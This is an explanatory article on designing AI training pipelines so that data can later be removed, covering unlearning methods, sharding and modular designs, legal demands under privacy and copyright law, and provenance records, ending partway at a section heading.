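# Designing AI Training Pipelines So That Data Can Be Removed Later

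## What removing training data means and why ordinary training makes it costly

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Removal may be needed when a person demands that their personal data be erased, a publisher objects to the copying of its articles, or a developer finds that some training text teaches a dangerous skill. A neural network has no separate record to find and delete, as a database does, because training turns all the data into one large set of numbers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that "removing" data from a model therefore typically means training a new one on a dataset that lacks it. Developers can instead plan for removal before training starts, by controlling which parts of the model each kind of data may affect.

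### How data enters a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, of which large models have billions. The weights start out random. The training program runs the model on a small batch of text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. It also computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This update is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size.

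Common optimizers, the programs that carry out these steps, use earlier gradients as well as the latest one. AdamW, for example, keeps running averages of earlier gradients for every weight and uses them to scale the next step. These averages are the optimizer's state. Abdullah X (2025) notes in *Unlearning at Scale* that two copies of a model with equal weights but different optimizer states can train into different models. A record therefore leaves traces in both the weights and the optimizer state, and a developer who wants to continue training after a removal has to clean both.

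Training runs in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, uses a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training is the series of fine-tuning steps that turns a pretrained model into a usable product, often by training on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which updates the model based on scores for its own answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of capability gains to post-training, but pretraining still uses nearly all the data. For the open model SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of mid-training (a continuation of pretraining on other data mixtures) and 37.5 billion of post-training, which is about a third of one percent of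 the total. Post-training takes a larger share of the time than of the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, gives about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions, most of them on 1,024 GPUs, and about 9 days for post-training.

How much training a developer has to repeat to remove a record depends largely on when the record entered. If it entered during post-training, the developer can restart from the pretrained model. If it entered early in pretraining, the developer has to rerun everything after that point. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, likewise considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn than pretraining data.

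### Why subtraction fails

One published method, amnesiac machine learning, logs every training update and, on request, reverses the updates that involved the unwanted record. A model with a single weight is enough to show what goes wrong. Let the weight start at 0, let each record be a target number, and let each step move the weight halfway to the target. (This is gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.5.)

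| Step | Weight, training with A | Weight, training without A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Record A, target 8 | 4 | 0 (skipped) |
| Record B, target 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Record C, target 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Record A raised the weight by 4, but subtracting 4 from the final weight of 4.5 gives 0.5, while training without A ends at 3.5. The results differ because A also changed the updates from records B and C. B lowers the weight by 1 when A is included and raises it by 1 when A is left out. C raises it by 1.5 with A and by 2.5 without. B's change therefore offsets 2 of A's original 4 and C's offsets 1, leaving A with a net influence of 1. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a general problem, since training is incremental and every update after a given record depends implicitly on that record.

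In the toy model anyone can work out the right correction, since each later step simply halves what A contributed. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, derived what the same calculation involves for a neural network. They approximate the weights after $t$ steps as

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i), \qquad f(i) = -\eta H_i\Big(-\eta\sum_{j<i} g_j + \sum_{j<i} f(j)\Big).$$

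Here $w_0$ is the starting weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g_i$ is the gradient of batch $i$ at the starting weights. $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how batch $i$'s gradient changes as the weights move. A record's share of the first sum is easy to add back; in the toy run it is the 4. The terms $f(i)$ hold the interactions, and each $f(i)$ contains all the earlier ones. A's shares of them are the −2 and the −1. Even the dominant part of this second sum has $t-1$ terms that involve the record, and each takes at least as much compute as a gradient. With one record per batch, computing them takes about as much compute as training. With $b$ records per batch, it takes $1/b$ as much. The result is still only approximate.

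Real networks are also unstable early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a small image classifier, slightly changed one, and trained both with identical data order and randomness. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions, and blending their weights raised the loss. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had a much weaker effect. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable during later fine-tuning. Leaving out one early batch is a similar disturbance, so there is little reason to expect a short correction to the final weights to produce the model that retraining would have.

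### Exact removal

The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The retraining reference is the model that the same training procedure would have produced without the forget set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a recent survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), denotes the training algorithm by $\mathcal{A}$, the training data by $\mathcal{D}$, and the resulting weights by $\theta = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$. In this notation, the forget set is $\mathcal{D}_f$, the retain set is $\mathcal{D}_r$, and the retraining reference is $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$.

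Repeating the same training procedure does not give the same weights every time, because programs shuffle the data at random and parallel processors finish in varying order. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define removal by comparing distributions of models (their Definition III.1). Let $D$ be a dataset, and let $D'$ be $D$ plus one user's data $d_u$. Removal is exact when training on $D'$ and then unlearning $d_u$ would produce, over many repetitions, the same distribution of models as training on $D$ alone.

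Nobody can confirm this by inspecting one finished model, because the same data can produce different weights and different datasets can produce the same weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure, or as Liu puts it, "the algorithm is the proof". The definition also doesn't specify whether the weights must match or only the input-output behaviour. Thudi and colleagues show that these differ, since reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its outputs.

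A developer who claims that removal is exact, bit for bit, has to specify in even more detail which retraining the result matches. When the developer drops some examples, the program can leave their slots empty or repack the remaining examples into full batches. Both runs exclude the forget set, but Abdullah X found that they ended in different states in all four deletion tests on a model with 160 million parameters.

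The guarantee is also limited. It covers one training run, so any information about the forget set already in the starting weights stays there, as *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) acknowledges for its own method. The guarantee does not constrain outputs. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a retrained model might still produce a deleted phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Exact removal can also hurt the people whose data remains. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, prove that for certain tasks an adversary who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions and observing the perfectly retrained results. Language models are a different setting, but the proof means that matching the result of retraining does not fully define privacy.

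### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning modifies a finished model to behave as if it had not been trained on the forget set, but doesn't guarantee that the influence is gone. A typical method takes gradient steps that raise the loss on the forget set, along with ordinary training steps on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities. Some methods come with a proof that the result is statistically close to retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the bounds in these proofs stay above zero, whereas removal requires zero influence.

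Most methods rely on tests, and the choice of test matters. A common one is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a record was in the training data. Thudi and colleagues built 27 sets of three image classifiers, each containing an original model, a retrained model and one altered by amnesiac unlearning. They compared a membership score for the unlearned record with the distance between the altered and retrained models' weights. The correlation was −0.29 on one dataset and −0.02 on the other, so a better score did not indicate a model closer to the retrained one. Weight distance is itself a noisy measure, because the weights also differ between two proper retrainings.

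Researchers disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. *Position* (2026) would reserve the term for methods that aim to match the retraining reference, and would exclude those that train a model to refuse, overwrite its answers or make certain outputs unlikely. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for reversing the effect of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole body of knowledge the examples came from. By these definitions, a developer could untrain ten virology papers perfectly and still have a model that is good at virology.

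### Three kinds of guarantee

Designs for removal differ in how a developer can justify saying that the data's influence is gone. In some designs, removal is exact by construction. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* gives the formal condition that the part of the model that remains must depend only on the starting weights, the retain set and the random choices made in training on the retain set. If the forget set is replaced with any other data of the same size, the distribution of the remaining part must not change.

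Other designs offer localization, supported by tests. Training steers what the model learns from chosen data into known parameters, which the developer can later switch off, but shared parameters may learn from that data as well. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), each hazardous subject has its own module, and batches on that subject also update the shared weights with a set probability, one half in the main experiments. Deleting the module leaves behind whatever the shared weights learned. Developers can only find out how much that is by measuring it, either by comparing the model with one that never trained on the data or by running a relearning test, which fine-tunes the model briefly on related data to see how fast the knowledge returns. Some designs that look like plain deletion also rely on tests. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026)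 removes data by deleting keys from a memory attached to the model, and describes its support as empirical evidence from membership inference, without formal guarantees.

The weakest kind of removal is suppression, where the developer alters a finished model or blocks its outputs, because the information may still be in the weights.

| Design | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shards (separate parts of the data, each with its own model) | Exact by construction | No information passes between the models |
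| Checkpoints (saved copies from during training) with replay | Exact by construction | A full log of the run and a copy from before the forget set |
| Adapters (small added sets of parameters), prompts and external stores | Exact by construction | The data never entered the main model |
| Experts (parallel blocks), one for each data owner | Exact by construction | No shared part trained on that owner's data |
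| Removable modules for hazardous subjects | Localized | Little leaks into the shared weights |
| Removable neurons for each source | Localized | Little leaks into the shared neurons |
| Filtering before training | Exact by construction | The filter caught every item |
| Approximate unlearning, refusal training, output filters | Suppressed | The influence does not resurface |

### What isolation costs

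Except for replay, all the exact designs that allow later removal keep data separate, which limits how much a model can learn across sources. In the toy run, A was hard to remove because each step depended on earlier ones, but the same dependence lets a model combine what it learns from many sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes this conflict between deletion, which is cleanest when each source's contribution is separate, and generalization, which depends on learning from the sources jointly.

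*SoK* (2026), a survey, explains that with more shards, each removal takes less computation, but each model has less training data and the developer has more models to maintain. Bourtoule and colleagues found that using 20 shards reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on simple tasks but by more than 19 on ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task with 1,000 categories. Liu suspects that large language models would perform poorly under heavy sharding because their performance improves reliably with scale, though he thinks newer ways of merging models might change that.

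This loss can be avoided. *FlexOlmo* (2025) combines experts trained independently on different owners' data, and reports that the result beats a standard mixture of experts trained on the combined data with the same amount of computation. But its corpus was divided into one public portion and seven specialised ones, each a large, coherent body of text. Dividing the data more finely is harder because, as Ghosal and colleagues observe, giving every source its own block makes the parameter count grow in proportion to the number of sources. Their Wikipedia experiment would have needed about six million blocks.

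Localized designs give up some separation to recover joint learning. Roland and colleagues can adjust this tradeoff with one parameter, the probability that a hazardous batch also updates the shared weights. Raising it makes the model better at the hazardous subject when the module is on, but the model also retains more knowledge of that subject when the module is off.

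## Turning a privacy, copyright or hazard demand into a specification

How much separation a developer should build into a pipeline depends on what people will later want removed. A privacy request usually covers one person's data, and a copyright claim covers particular works. A safety concern is about something the model can do, regardless of which training data produced that ability. Laws and court orders set some details, such as deadlines, but rarely define what removal means for a model's weights.

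### Erasure requests under privacy law

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies on listed grounds, for example when a person withdraws consent or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. It has exceptions, including freedom of expression and some research. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to respond, plus two more months if requests are complex or numerous. The California Consumer Privacy Act allows 45 days, extendable to 90.

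Bogen and colleagues say it is still debated whether Article 17 covers trained models as well as datasets, although machine learning researchers often assume it does. This depends partly on whether a model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed that question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. If a developer collects data unlawfully but then makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. Removing one person's posts exactly is not enough to pass this test, because everyone else's data may still be extractable.

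The EDPB says that regulators who find that a developer processed data unlawfully may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider its technical and financial feasibility and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. A training design that makes removal cheap would probably give the regulator an alternative to deleting the whole model, but also weaken any argument that removal would cost too much.

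The EDPB also lists measures that let people act before training starts. A developer can wait between collecting a dataset and using it, or offer an unconditional opt-out. Before training, removing a post is an ordinary database operation.

### Orders to delete whole models

In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' uploads. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the definition of the models covered, which includes "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from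 the app's users. Because of the words "in part", a model can fall under the order even if most of its training data came from elsewhere. The wording is less clear for a model built from separate components, only one of which had trained on the photos. A developer could argue that the order covers only that component, but a regulator might well disagree.

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) issued a similar order, telling the payments company Alipay to destroy a model that scored Apple App Store customers on whether they would have enough money to pay. According to the PIPC (2025), the Korean service Kakao Pay had sent Alipay its users' data without proper consent, first to build the model and then every day for almost five years. Since the model was built on that data, removing the unlawful part would probably have left little worth keeping. The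 commission also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won, and a Seoul court upheld the fine in June 2026 (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*).

US regulators may now be less inclined to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, describe deletion as a common remedy under the FTC's former chair, Lina Khan. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures" but said they were still an option. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

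*Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them, even though the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. So a developer can lose a model because of data that another company had no right to share. As proof, Clarifai sent the FTC a certification. According to the article, it is unknown whether the models survive elsewhere, for instance through licensing or in derived models.

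Authorities have sometimes accepted suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. More recently, Canadian regulators investigated ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists, under correction and deletion, a tool that blocks specific personal details about public figures from the model's outputs. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI has also retired the earlier models that broke Canadian privacy rules.

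Suppression was also most developers' method in July 2025, when the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought researchers and regulators together. Gray and Smith (2025) report in *Technologist Roundtable* that the group thought developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning.

### Copyright claims

Copyright protects a work's expression, such as its wording, but not its facts or ideas. A developer might copy a work when collecting it and again when training on it, and the model might reproduce it in an output. Courts can treat each of these copies differently.

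The outcome of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors, depended on how Anthropic had collected the books. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In a settlement later that year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, along with its copies of those files. The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model, and authors can still sue over infringing outputs. The main remedy was money, which Liu had suggested more generally as an alternative to unlearning, since data owners who are paid fairly have less reason to demand removal.

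The Munich Regional Court's November 2025 judgment in *GEMA v. OpenAI* applies to model weights as well as outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the copies in the outputs. It granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure and damages, and refused OpenAI a six-month grace period. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the images.

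If other courts follow the Munich court, an output filter will not be enough, because the copy in the weights will remain. But that court objected to memorized text, so a model that trained on the lyrics without memorizing them would presumably not contain a copy in this sense. If courts follow the London court instead, the copies in the dataset and the outputs will matter more. A developer training a model now cannot know which view will win in a given country. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing material, as Bogen and colleagues note.

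Even when exact removal takes little compute, it provides weak evidence about whether a work caused a model's output. A developer accused of copying could retrain without the plaintiff's work and argue that a similar output from the new model shows the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because the remaining data may contain other copies of the work or works derived from it. If the output instead changes after retraining, randomness in training could be the reason.

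### Hazards, where nobody names the records

A safety demand usually starts with something a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers can find and delete a few hazardous items as records, and Bogen and colleagues give the example of the smallpox virus's molecular structure. Most of the difficulty comes from material that is harmless on its own but dangerous in combination. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum, but deleting all of high school chemistry would remove far too much.

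The developer therefore has to construct the forget set, usually by deciding which subjects count as hazardous and then searching for text about them. Xu and colleagues warn that an ability may come from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set can leave out some of the data that contributed to it. In that case, a developer could remove the whole forget set exactly and still fail to remove the ability.

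### Removing data, removing knowledge and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for goals that require different methods and different evidence. Removing data means producing a model that never trained on certain items. Removing knowledge means the model can no longer work something out from any source. Suppressing outputs means users don't see certain content, even if the model could produce it.

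A developer can only delete what is in the dataset, but models also learn things that no single item states. In Gray and Smith's example, one text mentions that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday, and another that John's house is in Washington, DC. Together they reveal that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but a search for texts that say so would find nothing to delete.

A model can also learn from other data what it learned from the deleted data. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The dataset contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings of Mickey Mouse, but it contains personal photographs in which the character appears, and the model can still generate a recognisable Mickey. To prevent this by deleting data, a developer would have to delete a wider set of images, and it is hard to say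 where to stop. Deleting every cartoon mouse might work, but it would also remove much material that infringes nothing.

The knowledge can also come back through the prompt. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records, but the retain set has records from many similar patients. If a user then gives the model the patient's age, address and other public details, the model may correctly infer the patient's health status by combining them with what it learned from the other patients. The same can happen with hazards if a user pastes in a technical paper and asks the model to explain the difficult parts. Exact removal has worked as defined in both cases, because a model retrained without the removed data would behave the same way.

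Suppression leaves the information in the weights and can also require the developer to keep that information elsewhere in the system. For example, a filter that blocks Spider-Man has to recognise the character, and a filter that blocks a person's private details may need a list of them.

This argument is convincing as a warning about guarantees, but it doesn't show that removing data has little effect on what a model can do. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may make similar outputs less likely. How much less likely depends on how many other sources the model can learn the same thing from, which a developer can measure. The prompt objection is strong when users already have the missing information or can easily look it up, and weaker when they would not know what to look for. For some demands, it hardly matters whether the model keeps the ability. If people object because nobody asked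 their permission, removing their data answers the objection even if the model can still make similar inferences from data that others agreed to share.

### What the designer has to decide before training

Xu and colleagues describe a removal request by its target, the authority behind it, its granularity, the parts of the system it covers and how long the removal must last, among other things. A designer has to estimate most of these before any request arrives. The designer needs to settle the granularity, or unit of removal, first. Datasets are rarely organised by person, and even with a complete list of someone's photos, the designer still has to decide whether to delete family pictures that also show other people.

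The number and timing of requests matter as much as the unit. Liu suggests that developers could collect requests and handle them together at a yearly retraining, with lawmakers setting deadlines to suit. Under the present limits, that is too slow. If a developer starts a removal run every $P$ days and each run takes $R$ days, a request that just misses one run has to wait $P + R$ days. To meet a deadline of $D$ days every time, the developer needs

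$$P + R \le D.$$

At Olmo 3's pace, a full rerun takes about 56 days, so it cannot meet a one-month deadline. With the GDPR's extension to three months, or about 90 days, the developer would have to start a new run at least every 34 days, before the previous one had finished. If the removable data entered only in post-training, $R$ would be 9 days, the length of that stage, and a run every 21 days would meet even a 30-day deadline. Developers can also place data according to how likely it is to attract requests. A report on the EDPB's website suggests grouping the data most likely to attract them in one shard, so that fewer shards need retraining.

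The developer also has to decide whether the removal target is a set of records or an ability, and whether to publish the weights. Publishing them limits what any later removal can achieve, because the developer cannot change copies that other people hold. The developer also cannot enforce filters on those copies, since a filter is part of the surrounding system and whoever runs the weights can leave it out.

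The last decision is what proof to require. Liu separates demands to withdraw access to data, which include most privacy and copyright claims, from demands to correct a model's behaviour. Withdrawal may require proof that the data no longer contributes to the model, but good test results may be enough for correction. Gray and Smith add that the test has to fit the aim. A test for word-for-word copying suits a copyright claim, but it would not show whether a model still retains facts about a person.

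Three cases show how different the answers can be. In the first, a forum user asks a developer to remove several hundred posts. In the second, a news publisher withdraws its archive when a licence ends. In the third, a developer wants a general model without knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. The deadlines in the first case come from the laws above, and the other entries are reasonable planning assumptions.

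| | One person's posts | One publisher's archive | One hazardous field of biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One account | One publisher, with the option of removing single articles | A subject area spread over many sources |
| Number and timing of requests | Many small requests at unpredictable times | A few large ones, often foreseeable from contracts or lawsuits | One decision, which the developer can make before training |
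| Deadline | EU: one month, extendable to three; California: 45 days, extendable to 90 | The date in the licence or court order | Before general release |
| Target | Records | Records, and any memorized text | An ability |
| If the developer publishes the weights | Removal affects only later versions | Removal affects only later versions, and old copies may bring further claims | The release must leave out the hazardous part, and outsiders may try to retrain it |
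| Proof owed | A log showing which model versions exclude the posts | A training record that the publisher or a court's expert can check | Tests of the ability, including relearning tests |
| Suitable guarantee | Exact removal | Exact removal | Localization with strong test results, or filtering before training |

For the forum user, the developer should ask whether the complaint is about the use of the posts or about what the model reveals. Other people may have quoted the posts, and news articles may contain the same facts. Deleting the user's own posts leaves those sources in place, so a user who wants a chatbot such as ChatGPT to stop giving out an address needs suppression as well.

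The publisher's demand can be hard to specify even though a large archive has a name and often a contract. Other sites may have republished its articles, and the publisher may not own the rights to everything it printed. If a freelance writer withdraws one article, a pipeline that can only remove the whole archive will also remove thousands of articles that the developer is still entitled to use. The contract can settle in advance whether the developer must be able to remove single articles or only the whole archive, and whether it must also remove copies collected from other sites.

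In the biology case, the developer needs to set a limit on how well the model may perform on hazardous tasks, and another on how much ordinary biology knowledge it may lose. Xu and colleagues recommend declaring such thresholds before judging whether a removal succeeded. The developer also has to decide whether anyone should keep access to the hazardous knowledge, since vaccine researchers may have good reasons to use it. To be able to switch the ability on for them, the developer has to keep it in a separate part of the model instead of excluding the data from training.

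## Recording where data came from and which models it reached

A developer can only remove data it can find. A person may ask for an account's posts to be deleted, or a publisher may withdraw a website's articles, but the training program reads long files of tokens that don't identify the account or website. To match these requests to the data, the developer needs a provenance record, which is a log of where each item of data came from and which training runs used it. The developer has to write most of this record while collecting the data, because later processing discards much of the information.

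*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where some records of where the data came from had already been lost. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. The developers leave out web pages whose owners have objected to AI crawlers. For images, this works if the dataset kept the address of the page where each image appeared. Some datasets kept only the address of the server that hosts the file, or the name of another dataset, and the developers report that filtering these by website is not technically possible.

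### What a record contains

This is an invented record for one article in a publisher's archive.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | doc-48213907 |
| Fingerprints | Hash of the page as collected; hash of the cleaned text |
| Source | Web address, website, dataset name and version |
| Date collected | 14 March 2025 |
| Licence or consent | Publisher's licence, valid until 31 December 2027; no opt-out on the site at the last check, 2 June 2026 |
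| Rights holder | A freelance author, who licensed the article to the publisher |
| Subject label | Virology, score 0.83, from version 4 of the classifier |
| Copies and derived items | Two reprints, one German translation, 40 synthetic question-and-answer pairs |
| Training runs | Model A, second stage of pretraining, read twice |
| Later models | Model B, which continued from A; Model C, which trained on A's answers |
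| Status | In use |

The identifier has to stay the same when the dataset changes. Row numbers don't, because deleting one row renumbers all the rows after it. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes completely if a single character of the text changes. For example, the Apertus pipeline replaces email addresses with a marker, so the hash of an original page containing one wouldn't match the text that the model read. Keeping a hash of the original page and another of the edited text solves this.

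The most complete records for Apertus cover whole datasets. Xu, Turki and colleagues list each collection's upstream source, version, declared licence and component datasets, with details of single items "where available". These records are enough to withdraw a dataset, but withdrawing one freelance article requires a record for every item. The team also prefers sources that keep the original web addresses, so that it can filter them later.

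The entry for training runs shows which models an item reached and at what stage. Replaying a run without the item requires a much more detailed log of every training step. The developer also has to track processed copies. Apertus converts images to tokens once and reuses the token files in later runs, so deleting the original image would leave a usable copy.

Storing these records is cheap. At 500 bytes per item, records for 3.2 billion documents would take up 1.6 terabytes, while the Apertus team processes hundreds of terabytes of web data. Most of the expense comes from finding out facts such as who owns an article.

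### From a request to a removal closure

The removal closure is everything a removal demand covers: the named items, their copies and near-copies, data derived from them, and models trained on any of these. In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues represent a system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component copies, derives from or might influence another. Their closure also includes anything that could restore the data, which would cover backups. They want unknown lineage disclosed separately, so that no one mistakes a gap in the records for a completed search.

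For the article above, a developer could build the data part of the closure in five steps:

1. Look up the web address to find the named item.
2. Search for its hash to find exact duplicates. Apertus 1.0 used three English web datasets that are overlapping selections from the same crawls, so one page could enter several times even if each dataset had no duplicates.
3. Compare word sequences to find near-duplicates, such as a reprint with a new headline.
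4. Search for long passages to find quotations. A translation shares almost no words with the original, so the developer needs either a note made at the time of translation or a model that compares meanings.
5. Look up which synthetic data used the article as input. If nobody logged this during generation, there may be no reliable way to reconstruct it.

A common test for the third step splits each text into all its runs of five consecutive tokens. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs, their similarity is

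$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The developer chooses a threshold above which two texts count as copies.

After finding a copy, the developer still has to decide whether to delete it. For example, a review that quotes two sentences of the article belongs to someone else, and the quotation may be lawful. The developer could remove the two sentences and keep the rest of the review, but only if its records and tools work on passages as well as whole documents.

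### How much near-copies matter

Models memorize from altered copies as well as exact ones. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted sequences in training data and measured how well a membership test could detect them afterwards. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. A single copy gave 0.59 and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Replacing 4 tokens in the repeated copies lowered the score to 0.87, and replacing 32, about a third of the sequence, lowered it to 0.68, which is still higher than for a single copy.

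A search for near-duplicates can easily miss such copies. If 4 random tokens change in a passage of 100, about four fifths of the five-token runs survive, and $J$ is about 0.7. If 32 tokens change, $J$ falls to about 0.08. A search with a threshold of 0.8 would miss both copies.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested what happens when a removal leaves near-copies behind. They trained image classifiers on datasets with several altered versions of each target image, retrained from scratch without the target, and tried to reconstruct it from the new model. They could recover little of the target when the data contained no altered versions, but when it did, the reconstruction still closely resembled the target. Removing five altered versions along with the target largely solved the problem, and on pictures of clothing, accuracy was only 0.5% lower than after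 removing the target alone.

For language, they fine-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on questions and answers, including 50 paraphrases of each target. They applied eight approximate unlearning methods to the target alone. Seven of the methods left a 1-billion-parameter model better at answering the paraphrases than it had been before fine-tuning. The eighth removed that ability, but by ruining the model's answers. When the researchers added noise and included paraphrases in the unlearning, the scores fell nearly to their level before fine-tuning. They did not retrain the language models, because of the cost.

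The retraining behind the image result was exact, but the forget set was too small, though Xu, Zhang and colleagues present the result as a gap in retraining itself. No removal method can correct for an incomplete forget set, so the developer has to work out the closure, meaning everything the set should include, before removing anything.

Even removing all the matching text found by a wide search may not stop a model from reproducing a passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) identified sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleted all training sequences that overlapped with them by a set number of tokens, and trained new models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. The new models could still complete some of the sequences, in some cases because shorter overlaps remained in the data and in others because the text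 was predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, notes that much of the memorized text was software licences and other boilerplate. A distinctive news article should be harder to complete without a copy, so these results apply more to predictable text than to a typical copyright claim.

### Following the data into later models

Apertus 1.5 started from the finished weights of Apertus 1.0, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers continued training with about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. They reset the optimizer's state, but the weights kept whatever version 1.0 had learned. To exactly remove from version 1.5 a document that version 1.0 trained on, they would have to redo both training runs.

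Distillation, which trains a student model, often a smaller one, to imitate a teacher model's outputs, creates a less visible link. The student may never train on the original article, so a log of its training data won't show the connection. A text search of that data can catch a passage that the teacher reproduces, but will probably miss a fact that it restates in different words. Some developers also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone.

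When a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, how much content passes between them depends on the questions the larger model is asked and how much of its output the developer uses. A larger model answering arithmetic questions is unlikely to repeat a news article from its training data, but some of the article's influence could still reach the smaller model. To remove the article exactly, the developer would have to retrain the larger model without it, generate all the answers again and train the smaller model on those. Deleting only the answers that mention the article would not be exact, because the article may have slightly changed the weights that produced every answer.

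Developers could measure part of the transfer between models by planting passages in the training data and testing whether a later or distilled model reproduces them. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put passages from old books into the version 1.0 data between 1 and 128 times to study memorization. Apertus would suit this test poorly because its training method skips some tokens when computing the loss, which suppresses word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions. The test would also miss facts and skills that the later model learns without the original wording.

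A merged model, made by averaging the weights of several models, inherits the data of all of them. This can be easier to undo, because if only one of the models trained on the article, the developer can average the others again. Doing so removes the article's influence exactly, as long as that model did not affect which others were chosen or their shares in the average.

If every link counts, the closure soon covers almost everything. Once a model trained on the article generates training data for the next model, all of that data depends very slightly on the article. A developer who promises exact removal has to accept this or prevent it, for example by generating synthetic data only with models that were never trained on removable data. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which links are too weak to follow and disclose that decision.

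Some links lead to people outside the company. People who download Apertus must first accept a use policy, and the download system helps the team reach those who deploy the model by letting it send them updates. However, Xu and colleagues note in their survey that when another party acknowledges a request, that does not verify that it removed anything.

### Opt-outs and deletion requests at Apertus

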